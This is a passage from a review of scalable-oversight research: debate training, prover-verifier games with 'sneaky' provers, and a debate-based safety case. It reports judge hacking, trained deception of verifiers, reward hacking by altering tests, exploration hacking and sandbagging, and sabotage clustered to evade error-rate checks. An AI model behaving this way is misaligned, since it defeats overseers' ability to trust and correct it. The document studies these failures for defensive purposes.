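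The results varied by problem. On some programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. One program used a formula to predict the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. A weak critique tested the formula on a center point with two neighbors, but it miscalculated the true value as 6, which matched the formula, and so found no error. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The true value is 5 (one move to reach the first neighbor, then four on average to reach the other), so the judge was right to reject the program but did so because of a wrong calculation.

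### Why the results differ

The three 2026 experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Mathematics with room to improve | Mathematics the solver had largely mastered | Programming, logic, formal proofs |
| **Pressure on players** | Long training run | Shorter training run | Best of 10 samples |
| **Private reasoning** | Yes | Yes, but short | None |
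| **Critiques** | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| **Main result** | Accuracy higher and lasting | Accuracy higher, judge worse | Critic helps, strengthening it does not |

The first two results agree more than they seem to. In both experiments, critics that could write at length hacked the judge, and Kenton and colleagues controlled this with a word limit. The Qwen team attributed the hacking to its rules, under which the critic spoke last and never gained by admitting that a solution was right. The standard debates at Google DeepMind shared both rules, yet the judge's verdicts there were much more reliable. Shorter critiques and a judge that often worked through the problem itself probably helped.

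The failure of frozen critics at Google DeepMind is harder to reconcile with Arcadia's finding that an ordinary critic is enough. The most likely explanation is that the solver in Arcadia's experiment never changed. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions the original model already writes, and an ordinary critic can handle those. A trained solver can learn to write solutions the original model would almost never produce, including ones that a frozen critic misses.

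Training also lets a model apply what it learned on one problem to others, which best-of-N does not. Kenton and colleagues found that when they cut the training data to a fifth, mathematical skill on new problems suffered more than the ability to convince the judge. They suggested that mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem, while a judge's weaknesses may be the same across problems. A solver that learns to impersonate the judge, for example, can do so on every problem. Arcadia's method would miss much of this danger, and so might underestimate the value of a critic that keeps learning. A direct test would train the same solver against a frozen critic and against a learning one, with everything else equal, and report both results in full.

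These models were also much more capable than those Guan and Hou trained in prover-estimator debate, whose models ended up playing in ways that gave the judge no useful information. Debate training seems to need a model that can already find some real flaws.

### Questions without an answer key

The 2026 training experiments at Google DeepMind and with the Qwen models used mathematics, where researchers could check the results. But debate is meant for tasks that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) cannot handle, such as open-ended research, long summaries and questions of value.

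A judge can check claims more easily in mathematics than when judging essays. Google DeepMind's judge could solve two-thirds of the math problems alone, and its transcripts show it redoing the algebra before rejecting a critic's bluff. It would have no similar way to check a claim that an essay is shallow. Kenton and colleagues expected persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to detect when there is no objective answer.

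The task was also harder than necessary because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even when a critic exposed a bad step, the answer could still be right, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out. Debate should work better when a single flaw is enough to reject the work, as when a research report cites a nonexistent experiment.

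Developers would also find it harder to set the rules. They can tell from the reward when a critic is winning almost every debate, but a solver that is hacking the judge just looks successful. Kenton and colleagues could see that their word limits worked because they could measure accuracy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggested using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the correct answers. This would help only if that model did not share the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment, a solver trained on its own judgments raised its pass rate from 72% to 94% while its true accuracy stayed at 20%, and a panel of three different models still accepted 55% of its errors.

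Brown-Cohen and Kenton mainly hope that debate will stop training from rewarding misconduct. A programming agent that gets a high score by altering the tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means, and a critic could expose the alteration before the judge rewards it. Nobody has tested this yet. The approach also requires the critic to try to win, and two copies of a model that already had hidden aims could instead cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore propose starting debate training before a model develops such aims.

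Debate training may also make a model less honest on other tasks. Developers discard the critic's statements, but at Google DeepMind the critic and solver shared one set of weights. The model that learned to solve problems honestly therefore also practiced inventing quotations and exaggerating flaws. The experiments did not measure whether this behavior spread to other tasks. Training the two roles as separate models would avoid the problem but would require twice the memory.

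## How do prover-verifier games differ, and what have they achieved?

In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the judge stayed fixed while the solver and critic learned to persuade it. A prover-verifier game trains the judge as well. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell which are correct. OpenAI ran the best-known version in 2024. Unlike debate, it was meant to make a model's solutions easier to check, a property researchers call legibility.

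### Questioning a prover that may lie

Prover-verifier games adapt the interactive proof, which complexity theorists introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may be arbitrarily powerful and may lie. Theorists often call the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, give a standard example. Arthur has two diagrams of points joined by lines, and Merlin claims that they are different networks, not one network with its points relabeled. Nobody knows a short certificate that would always prove this, but Arthur can test the claim:

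1. Arthur secretly picks one of the two networks at random and shuffles its labels.
2. He shows Merlin the shuffled network and asks which of the two it came from.
3. He repeats the test with fresh random choices.

If the networks are different, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either one, so Merlin has to guess. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so Arthur can check whether the networks differ without comparing them himself.

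A good interactive proof is complete, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can solve with perfect players. Interactive proofs need only one prover, which doesn't have to be honest.

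### Why it matters who commits first

In a classical interactive proof, a mathematician works out what Arthur should ask. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, wanted neural networks to discover the method themselves. In their game, the prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message. The verifier then gives a probability, v, that the answer is "yes". Each player tries to minimize a loss:

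prover's loss = −log v

verifier's loss = −log v if the answer is "yes", and −log(1 − v) if it is "no"

Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whatever the truth is. Their incentives therefore conflict only when the correct answer is "no".

The result depends on which player commits first to a strategy, meaning a rule for handling every question. Suppose that half the answers are "yes" and the prover commits first. If its messages differ between true and false claims, the verifier can learn to assign a probability of 99% to the true ones and 1% to the false ones, which gives the prover an average loss of 2.31. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier's best option is to assign 50% to every claim, and the prover's loss falls to 0.69, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues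 called this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

If the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept only evidence that it can check. The prover then gains by supplying real evidence for true claims and can do nothing for false ones. Anil and colleagues compared the possible orders:

| Order | Result at equilibrium |
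|---|---|
| **Prover commits, then verifier, then the question appears** | The prover's messages are useless |
| **Both commit at once, then the question appears** | Honest proofs are possible, but the verifier may also ignore the prover, who then has no reason to send anything useful |
| **Verifier commits before the question appears, and the prover responds** | Always complete and sound |
| **Verifier commits after the question appears** | The verifier can give the right answer to that one question without learning to check anything |

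The guarantee in the third row assumes that a complete and sound method exists for the task.

Computing the verifier-first equilibrium is difficult, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation and then tested the result. In one task, each small image contained a plus sign in one of two colors, and the prover claimed the same color for every image. The verifier could examine only part of each image. When the claim was true, the prover learned to send the location of the plus sign. When it was false, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

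The researchers then froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages to fool it. The verifier still accepted the true claims, and at least 99% of the claims it accepted were true. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim in the same test.

### A cousin of debate

Anil and colleagues took their inspiration from the proof systems of complexity theory. Their training method resembles that of GANs, and they hoped to borrow improvements from GAN research. They also cite the 2018 debate paper and the forum post in which Barnes and Christiano described their trials with human debaters. They saw their aim as close to the post's, which was to find out which kinds of argument lead reliably to the truth, but they discuss the post only as related work. So prover-verifier games did not come from the forum proposals, although they and debate both draw on the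 theory of powerful provers and weak verifiers, which Irving and colleagues also used.

### OpenAI's helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. They had found that when they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

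The researchers used grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, and added 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated. Both players were models from the GPT-4 family, but developers had used about 1,000 times as much computing power to pretrain the prover. Each round had four steps:

1. The researchers collected solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
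2. A fresh copy of the verifier learned from these labeled solutions to score correct ones higher.
3. A fresh copy of the prover practiced on other problems in one of two roles, which its instructions specified. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that did.
4. The new solutions joined the training data for the next verifier.

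The exact reward depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for other attempts at the same problem. For a solution that scored 0.8 above average, or one that scored below average, the rewards were:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct, 0.8 above average** | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Wrong, 0.8 above average** | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| **Correct or wrong, below average** | −1 | −1 |

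The reward in the table's last row kept both provers optimizing to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty for any solution of the wrong kind, but the two provers then wrote in noticeably different styles. The researchers suspected that the verifier was learning to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the rewards in the table, a very small classifier could distinguish the two provers almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but barely better than chance in the last round.

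The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then calculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one has no arithmetic errors but multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, giving 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father.

In later rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, but this depended on the verifier's size. Results were similar for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a very small verifier may be unable to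 check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They had not tuned the training separately for each size, so poor settings could also be responsible.

### The price of legibility

The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax. But people could judge the helpful prover's final solutions as accurately as those it wrote before training, which resembled human-written ones.

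To measure how clear the solutions were to people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. Across nearly 16,000 judgments, the contractors became faster and more accurate on solutions from later rounds. The training used no human judgments of clarity, so writing for a small language model had also made the solutions clearer to people.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence about deliberate deception is weaker. In an earlier pilot study, ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution, and they judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warned that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have made the contractors more accurate, but fatigue could explain the decline.

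If the decline is real, the small verifier is a reasonable stand-in for a person, because similar mistakes fool both. The training would also produce a model that is good at deceiving people. Kirchner and colleagues thought such a model could supply subtle errors for training critics like CriticGPT.

They also tested a version without roles, in which the prover maximized the verifier's score. After each round, a new verifier learned from the solutions that had fooled the last one. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This suggests that the separate roles matter for legibility, although the human judgments again came from the flawed pilot.

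### What the known answers make possible

In debate, the judge usually stays fixed and hears an opponent's objections before deciding. OpenAI's verifier learned in every round, but it read one solution at a time, with no opponent to point out errors. Kirchner and colleagues therefore compared their setup to consultancy. The distinction is not strict, since Anthropic's 2023 debate judge also learned from correct answers. Prover-estimator debate is not a prover-verifier game, despite the similar name. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory of it, the prover commits first.

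The most important difference from debate is that prover-verifier games need known correct answers. OpenAI's researchers used these answers to label the verifier's training data and to decide whether each solution suited the prover's role. This makes the game easier to run than debate. If the sneaky prover discovers a trick, the labels expose it, and the next verifier learns to reject it. A fixed debate judge can't be corrected this way, which is why Kenton and colleagues had to restrain critics with word limits. Known answers also let OpenAI's researchers see when the sneaky prover had begun to win, so they could end the round and retrain the verifier.

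But when developers know the answers, they can already use RLVR, which produced higher accuracy in this experiment. The game helps make correct solutions readable but does not help find them. Developers cannot run it directly on tasks where nobody can label the answers, such as open-ended research. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to write checkable solutions in many subjects with known answers would also write them in other subjects, but they could not test this because they trained on a single set of problems.

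The labels are also coarse, because they depend only on the final number and not on the reasoning.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have made legibility more important because developers train them mainly through RLVR. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the opening part of a reasoning model's work and measured how often they could reach the right answer from there, using more than 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open-weight models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th in how much its reasoning helped the weaker models. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, so a very accurate model need not be hard to follow.

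Kirchner and colleagues had proposed letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. They thought this might avoid the legibility tax. It would also avoid pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they feared could teach the model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then left it unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. As in OpenAI's game, a smaller verifier learned from both. These were the accuracies on 1,024 new school mathematics problems:

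| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | 9.6% |
| **Solver alone** | 57.0% |
| **Solver with translator** | 56.9% |
| **Ordinary prover-verifier game** | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so legibility training barely reduced accuracy. This was nearly guaranteed because the rewards favored copying the answer. Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over two rounds, but they did not test whether the translations helped people check the solutions. About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator had to preserve those too, so the system is useful only if readers can tell which answers are wrong.

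The comparison with the ordinary game is also weaker than it looks. Kim and Lee's prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledged could be another main cause of its low score. They used small, old models, Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. A translated solution also does not necessarily show how the solver reached its answer, so people may be able to use it to check the mathematics without learning anything about the model's intentions.

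### Follow-up questions and fixed verifiers

In Anil's and Kirchner's games, the verifier cannot ask the prover questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that this limits Anil's 2021 game to problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. The theoretical limit rises to PSPACE if the verifier can ask follow-up questions, and to NEXP if it can question two provers that cannot communicate with each other. Adding cross-examination to debate also raises debate's limit to NEXP.

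In tests of several of these games on Python programs, GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether each program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. After training, the verifier in every game did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and the two games with follow-up questions produced the largest improvement, around 11%.

Part of this advantage came from the training method, which used only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly and so reinforced some verifiers' tendency to reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the method, the verifier that trained alone also became much more accurate. The change had little effect on the games' average accuracy but reduced the number of programs that a verifier misjudged every time. Hammond and Adam-Day also warned that these games train a powerful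 model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill might carry over to manipulating people.

Other researchers wrote the verifier by hand, which avoided the risk of training one that is easily fooled. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer to a simple program. For example, to prove that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 60 and 84, the model can show that 12 divides both and that 12 = 3 × 60 − 2 × 84. The equation means that any number that divides both 60 and 84 also divides 12, so none can be larger than 12. An ordinary model gave the right answer for almost all pairs but could not prove it. A model trained on successful proofs proved its answer 60.3% of the time, and adding intermediate steps to the training proofs raised this to 96.7%.

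Much larger models also have trouble with this kind of task. Shu and colleagues tested ten language models on 100 problems, each with a fixed verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in 62 cases on average, including 21 of the 40 that required a conversation. In some failures, it found the right method but broke the rules of the exchange or ran into other practical trouble. The researchers had deliberately made the test harder by discarding problems that every model in a weaker group could solve.

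Several training methods kept a learned verifier but dropped the sneaky prover. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver and a verifier together on mathematics so that each improves the other. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains one model to search for evidence and another to answer from it. It adds noise to make the evidence harder to use, rather than training an adversary. These methods are simpler, but the 2021 experiment showed the danger of training a verifier only with a cooperative partner. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which classifies images, builds on a framework that keeps the adversary, called Morgana.

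### Proofs that depend on human judgment

Classical interactive proofs require an exact mathematical description of every step of the computation. Human judgment has no such description, so the verifier can only ask people questions and accept their answers. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a second debater, but their approach requires one of the two debaters to argue for the truth.

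*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that one untrusted prover can be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it does not change when a small share of the judgments do. Suppose a conclusion rests on a million judgments and would stay the same if 1% of them were wrong. If the prover reports a false conclusion, more than 1% of the judgments it lists must be wrong. A verifier that checks 300 at random will find a wrong one about 95% of the time. Further proofs, which need no human input, show that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

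*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of oversight more efficient by relying on developers' ability to save and restore an AI's state. The verifier asks the prover a question, returns it to its earlier state and asks another. As in Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination, the prover cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first, because it has no memory of the first question. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset.

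Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a digit-recognizing judge like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. The verifier consulted this judge about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times. The verifier was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation used the judge more than about seven million times, because the verifier's other checks also took time. They measured the protocol's efficiency and did not train a language model to act as the prover.

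Both protocols work only for robust conclusions, and many important conclusions are not robust. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one of 1,000 passages is bad, a verifier that checks 300 of them at random will miss it 70% of the time.

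## Who carried these ideas into laboratories, and do laboratories use them?

Anyone could propose an oversight game in a blog post, but testing one on capable language models required computing power, staff and access to the models. To get these, researchers usually needed a job at an AI company or a grant. A few researchers who moved between companies, universities and government did much of the testing.

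### From OpenAI to a government institute

Irving joined Google Brain in 2015 to apply machine learning to theorem proving, then moved to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei were already working on safety. Barnes ran the trials with human debaters there. In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to join AI safety research. In a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution (*Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*), he said little followed apart from Barnes's work. He later failed to get debate research started at DeepMind, and regretted that the field had lost several years.

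Google DeepMind eventually ran major debate experiments, in 2024 and 2026. Irving was not an author of either paper, but Brown-Cohen, who had worked with him on the theory, was an author of both. Harri Edwards, another author of the 2026 paper, had worked on OpenAI's prover-verifier game. Leike co-authored the prover-verifier paper at OpenAI, along with the papers on summary critics and CriticGPT.

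Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he was executive director in December 2025. Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research. AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million program whose subjects included debate and questions about human judges that drew on Irving and Askell's paper. One question was whether training would improve if it gave more weight to judgments when the judge was more confident.

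In June 2026, Irving, Jacob Pfau and others from the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment research group, to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Their announcement, *Sequent*, set a target of 40 to 80 staff within two years.

### What New York University and Anthropic changed

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) presented a research agenda shared by New York University and Anthropic. Bowman credited the 2018 debate paper and later work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and Hubinger. But the agenda's version of debate no longer narrowed a dispute to a single claim, a step the complexity argument depends on. Its judges read an open-ended conversation and practiced on questions with known answers.

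Anthropic (2023) expected this format to be less brittle, but thought some questions would take an extreme amount of work to settle and others would perhaps be impossible. Bowman's example was a claim whose proof requires going through an exponential number of cases. The new format cannot handle such claims, which the 2018 game was meant for.

The new version relied on the judge's caution instead. A debater could answer every objection and still not win, because the judge was supposed to stay at 50% confidence until the evidence was fully satisfactory. Bowman preferred an unresolved debate to a wrong verdict. Even so, after months of practice, the university's human judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

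### The small groups of 2026

Elasky and Nakasako published their debate experiments as Palaestra Research. Elasky and colleagues thanked the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for its support and the AI company Thinking Machines for prepaid API credits to run models online. They built on software Arnesen had written for the debate project at New York University.

Arcadia Alignment is an eight-person team within Arcadia Impact, a London organization. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Draganov and Robertson recalled that the team began with an application to the Alignment Project, and described working closely with the institute's alignment team. Pfau also co-authored the group's first publication, *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. So although these groups were new, they depended on people and software from the earlier projects.

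### Did it help to have an author inside a laboratory?

Debate and critics had advocates at OpenAI, which ran experiments on both. Armstrong worked at a university institute, and his counterfactual oracle was tested in only one toy experiment. This suggests that a proposal needed an author inside a laboratory, but several cases don't fit that pattern.

Christiano proposed his own version of the erasure scheme before working at OpenAI, but it did not become a standard training method. Neither did the counterfactual oracle, which Tom Everitt and colleagues analyzed at DeepMind. Hubinger joined Anthropic after proposing market making, which has still had very few tests. Irving's failure to start debate research at DeepMind is the clearest evidence that having a proponent inside a laboratory was not enough, because he had helped propose debate and DeepMind had the means to test it.

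Other ideas reached laboratories without the alignment researchers who had proposed them. Google DeepMind's researchers took the equilibrium in Nash learning from social choice theory, not from Christiano's posts. Researchers outside OpenAI introduced prover-verifier games three years before OpenAI tried them.

Having an author inside a laboratory probably made an early experiment on a proposal more likely. The comparison can't show how much this mattered, though, because people who joined laboratories may also have favored ideas that suited the models being built there. For example, asking people to choose between two outputs gave OpenAI a practical way to train on human preferences. The counterfactual oracle, by contrast, addressed self-fulfilling forecasts, which OpenAI's language models were not trained to make.

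### What laboratories say they use

Developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Elasky and colleagues wrote that for tasks that are harder to check, such as creative writing and experimental design, developers rely substantially on labels from human experts, ratings from language models, or both. They cited the 2025 technical reports on two Chinese model families, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

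Human and AI feedback both have drawbacks. Developers usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels describe the model's current outputs less well as training changes it. To make AI ratings more reliable, developers often bring back human experts to write rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early form of RLAIF from 2022, similarly has a model judge answers against written principles.

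Of the methods documented in practice, trained critics most closely resemble the early game-theoretic proposals. Examples include DeepSeek's proof verifier and the checker that OpenAI uses to train its programming models. But their developers built them to find errors, not to win a contest against the model whose work they check.

*Comprehension Audits* claims that no frontier laboratory has documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production, which is the broadest published statement about the games themselves. Google DeepMind's 2026 work does not contradict it. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues presented debate as a promising research direction and did not say that Google had trained any released Gemini model with it.

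They expected AI judges to become more important because an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many for a person to evaluate quickly. People would then design the rules of the debate and audit its results instead of grading each output.

A lack of documentation is only moderate evidence that laboratories don't use these games, because companies keep many details of training secret. Even in a research paper, Kenton and colleagues described their training algorithm and mathematics problems only as "proprietary."

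### A safety case based on debate

A developer that relied on debate would have to make a safety case for the resulting system. This is the engineering term for a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to use for a specific purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one meant to rule out sabotage, such as faked results, by an AI agent that does research inside an AI company.

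In their scenario, the agent works in an offline datacenter for about 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacenter. The developer trains the agent with prover-estimator debate beforehand and continues this training while the agent is in use. To show that the arrangement is safe, the developer has to support four claims:

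| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent has learned to play the game nearly as well as possible** | A proof that efficient players exist, and signs that more training brings little improvement | No way to show that the agent isn't holding back |
| **An agent that plays this well is rarely wrong** | A proof about the game, and tests of human judges | No evidence that the arguments are stable, and doubts about human judgment |
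| **The agent does not become less accurate in use** | Continued training through debate | Checks that this training works as intended |
| **The few remaining mistakes cannot cause a disaster** | A secure datacenter, and an analysis of how sabotage could happen | Sabotage too subtle for the judge to notice |

The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. The debater's reward would then level off, just as it would if the debater had run out of better strategies. One proposed test is to keep training the opponent while the debater stays fixed. If the debater's reward doesn't fall, it probably wasn't withholding a better strategy.

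In the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AISI team called its belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence blank. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to create models that deliberately did badly in debates on some topics but not others. Researchers could use such models to test countermeasures. Guan and Hou's results also raise a more basic doubt about the first claim, because the small models they trained never learned to play prover-estimator debate well.

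The developer supports the second claim by imagining an exhaustive debate that covers every argument and counterargument, with a judge for each branch. This debate would be too large to run, so the developer has to prove that the real game gives nearly the same answers, then argue that the exhaustive debate would usually be right.

Prover-estimator debate was supposed to supply the proof, but its main theorem needed correcting in 2026. UK AISI also left the evidence for stability blank, and expected good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but their shared biases will not. A debater could also define a word differently in different subclaims, as in the dispute about the iceberg. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, which would expose this.

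The third and fourth claims require a low-stakes setting, in which the most harm one decision can do (ρ) times the number of decisions before the next round of training (k) is small compared with everything at stake. UK AISI assumed that every remaining mistake would be as harmful as possible, then asked whether the agent could make enough of them in one run.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and gets one wrong on average, and sabotage requires ten wrong actions to succeed. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could keep the same average by making ten mistakes in one run out of ten and none in the others. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to support the fourth claim. The sketch adds a second check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates the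 finished paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument along these lines. They wanted the sketch to show which research was missing. Pfau (2025) explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that dividing the argument into smaller problems lets people work on them in parallel. In its research agenda, UK AISI hoped that specialists in existing fields could solve many of these problems.

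*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers tend to write a justification after the system is built. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which covers training and continued use and was written before any such system existed.

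### Why progress was slow

Researchers often blame weak early models. Bowman said in December 2023 that models had only just become able to argue about the stories in QuALITY, which is why the university's first debates used people. His team had prepared graduate-level science questions that non-experts could not answer even by searching the web. GPT-4 with web search got only 39% right, so it was not ready to debate those questions. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that until about the start of 2025, models could not sustain more than two rounds of debate, fewer than the dozens imagined in the original proposal.

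Weak models also made good results hard to interpret. Irving pointed out that in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the honest side still won after the researchers stopped verifying quotations, even though a liar could then invent evidence. He concluded that the models were either bad at lying or inclined to tell the truth, so the experiment had not tested debate against a capable opponent.

Suitable test questions were also scarce. In a long enough debate about a QuALITY story, the debaters would quote all of it, so the judge could just read the story. Elasky and colleagues found that by 2026 most of the available benchmarks were either nearly solved or had unreliable answers. Their debates exposed mismatches between the instructions and the tests in the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, and they built a corrected version.

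Training two players added expense and technical problems. Michael estimated in 2024 that debate would need investment on the scale of RLHF to become competitive, and said it would be hard to reduce the risk of that investment in advance. Kenton and colleagues reported that debate made their software more complicated, and that two roles sharing one set of weights might interfere with each other's learning. Wells and colleagues, who ran the Qwen experiment, expected many versions of the game to fail (*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, 2026). They did not know whether fixing one exploit would produce a sound game or just lead to a subtler exploit.

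These difficulties do not fully explain the delay, because few people were trying to overcome them. Wells and colleagues had the impression that many safety researchers knew about AI debates but did not realize that the 2018 proposal was a training method. According to Irving, AI companies plan to rely mostly on monitoring and other practical measures until AI systems can do safety research themselves. He said that, as of March 2026, the companies had done hardly any work on obfuscated arguments.
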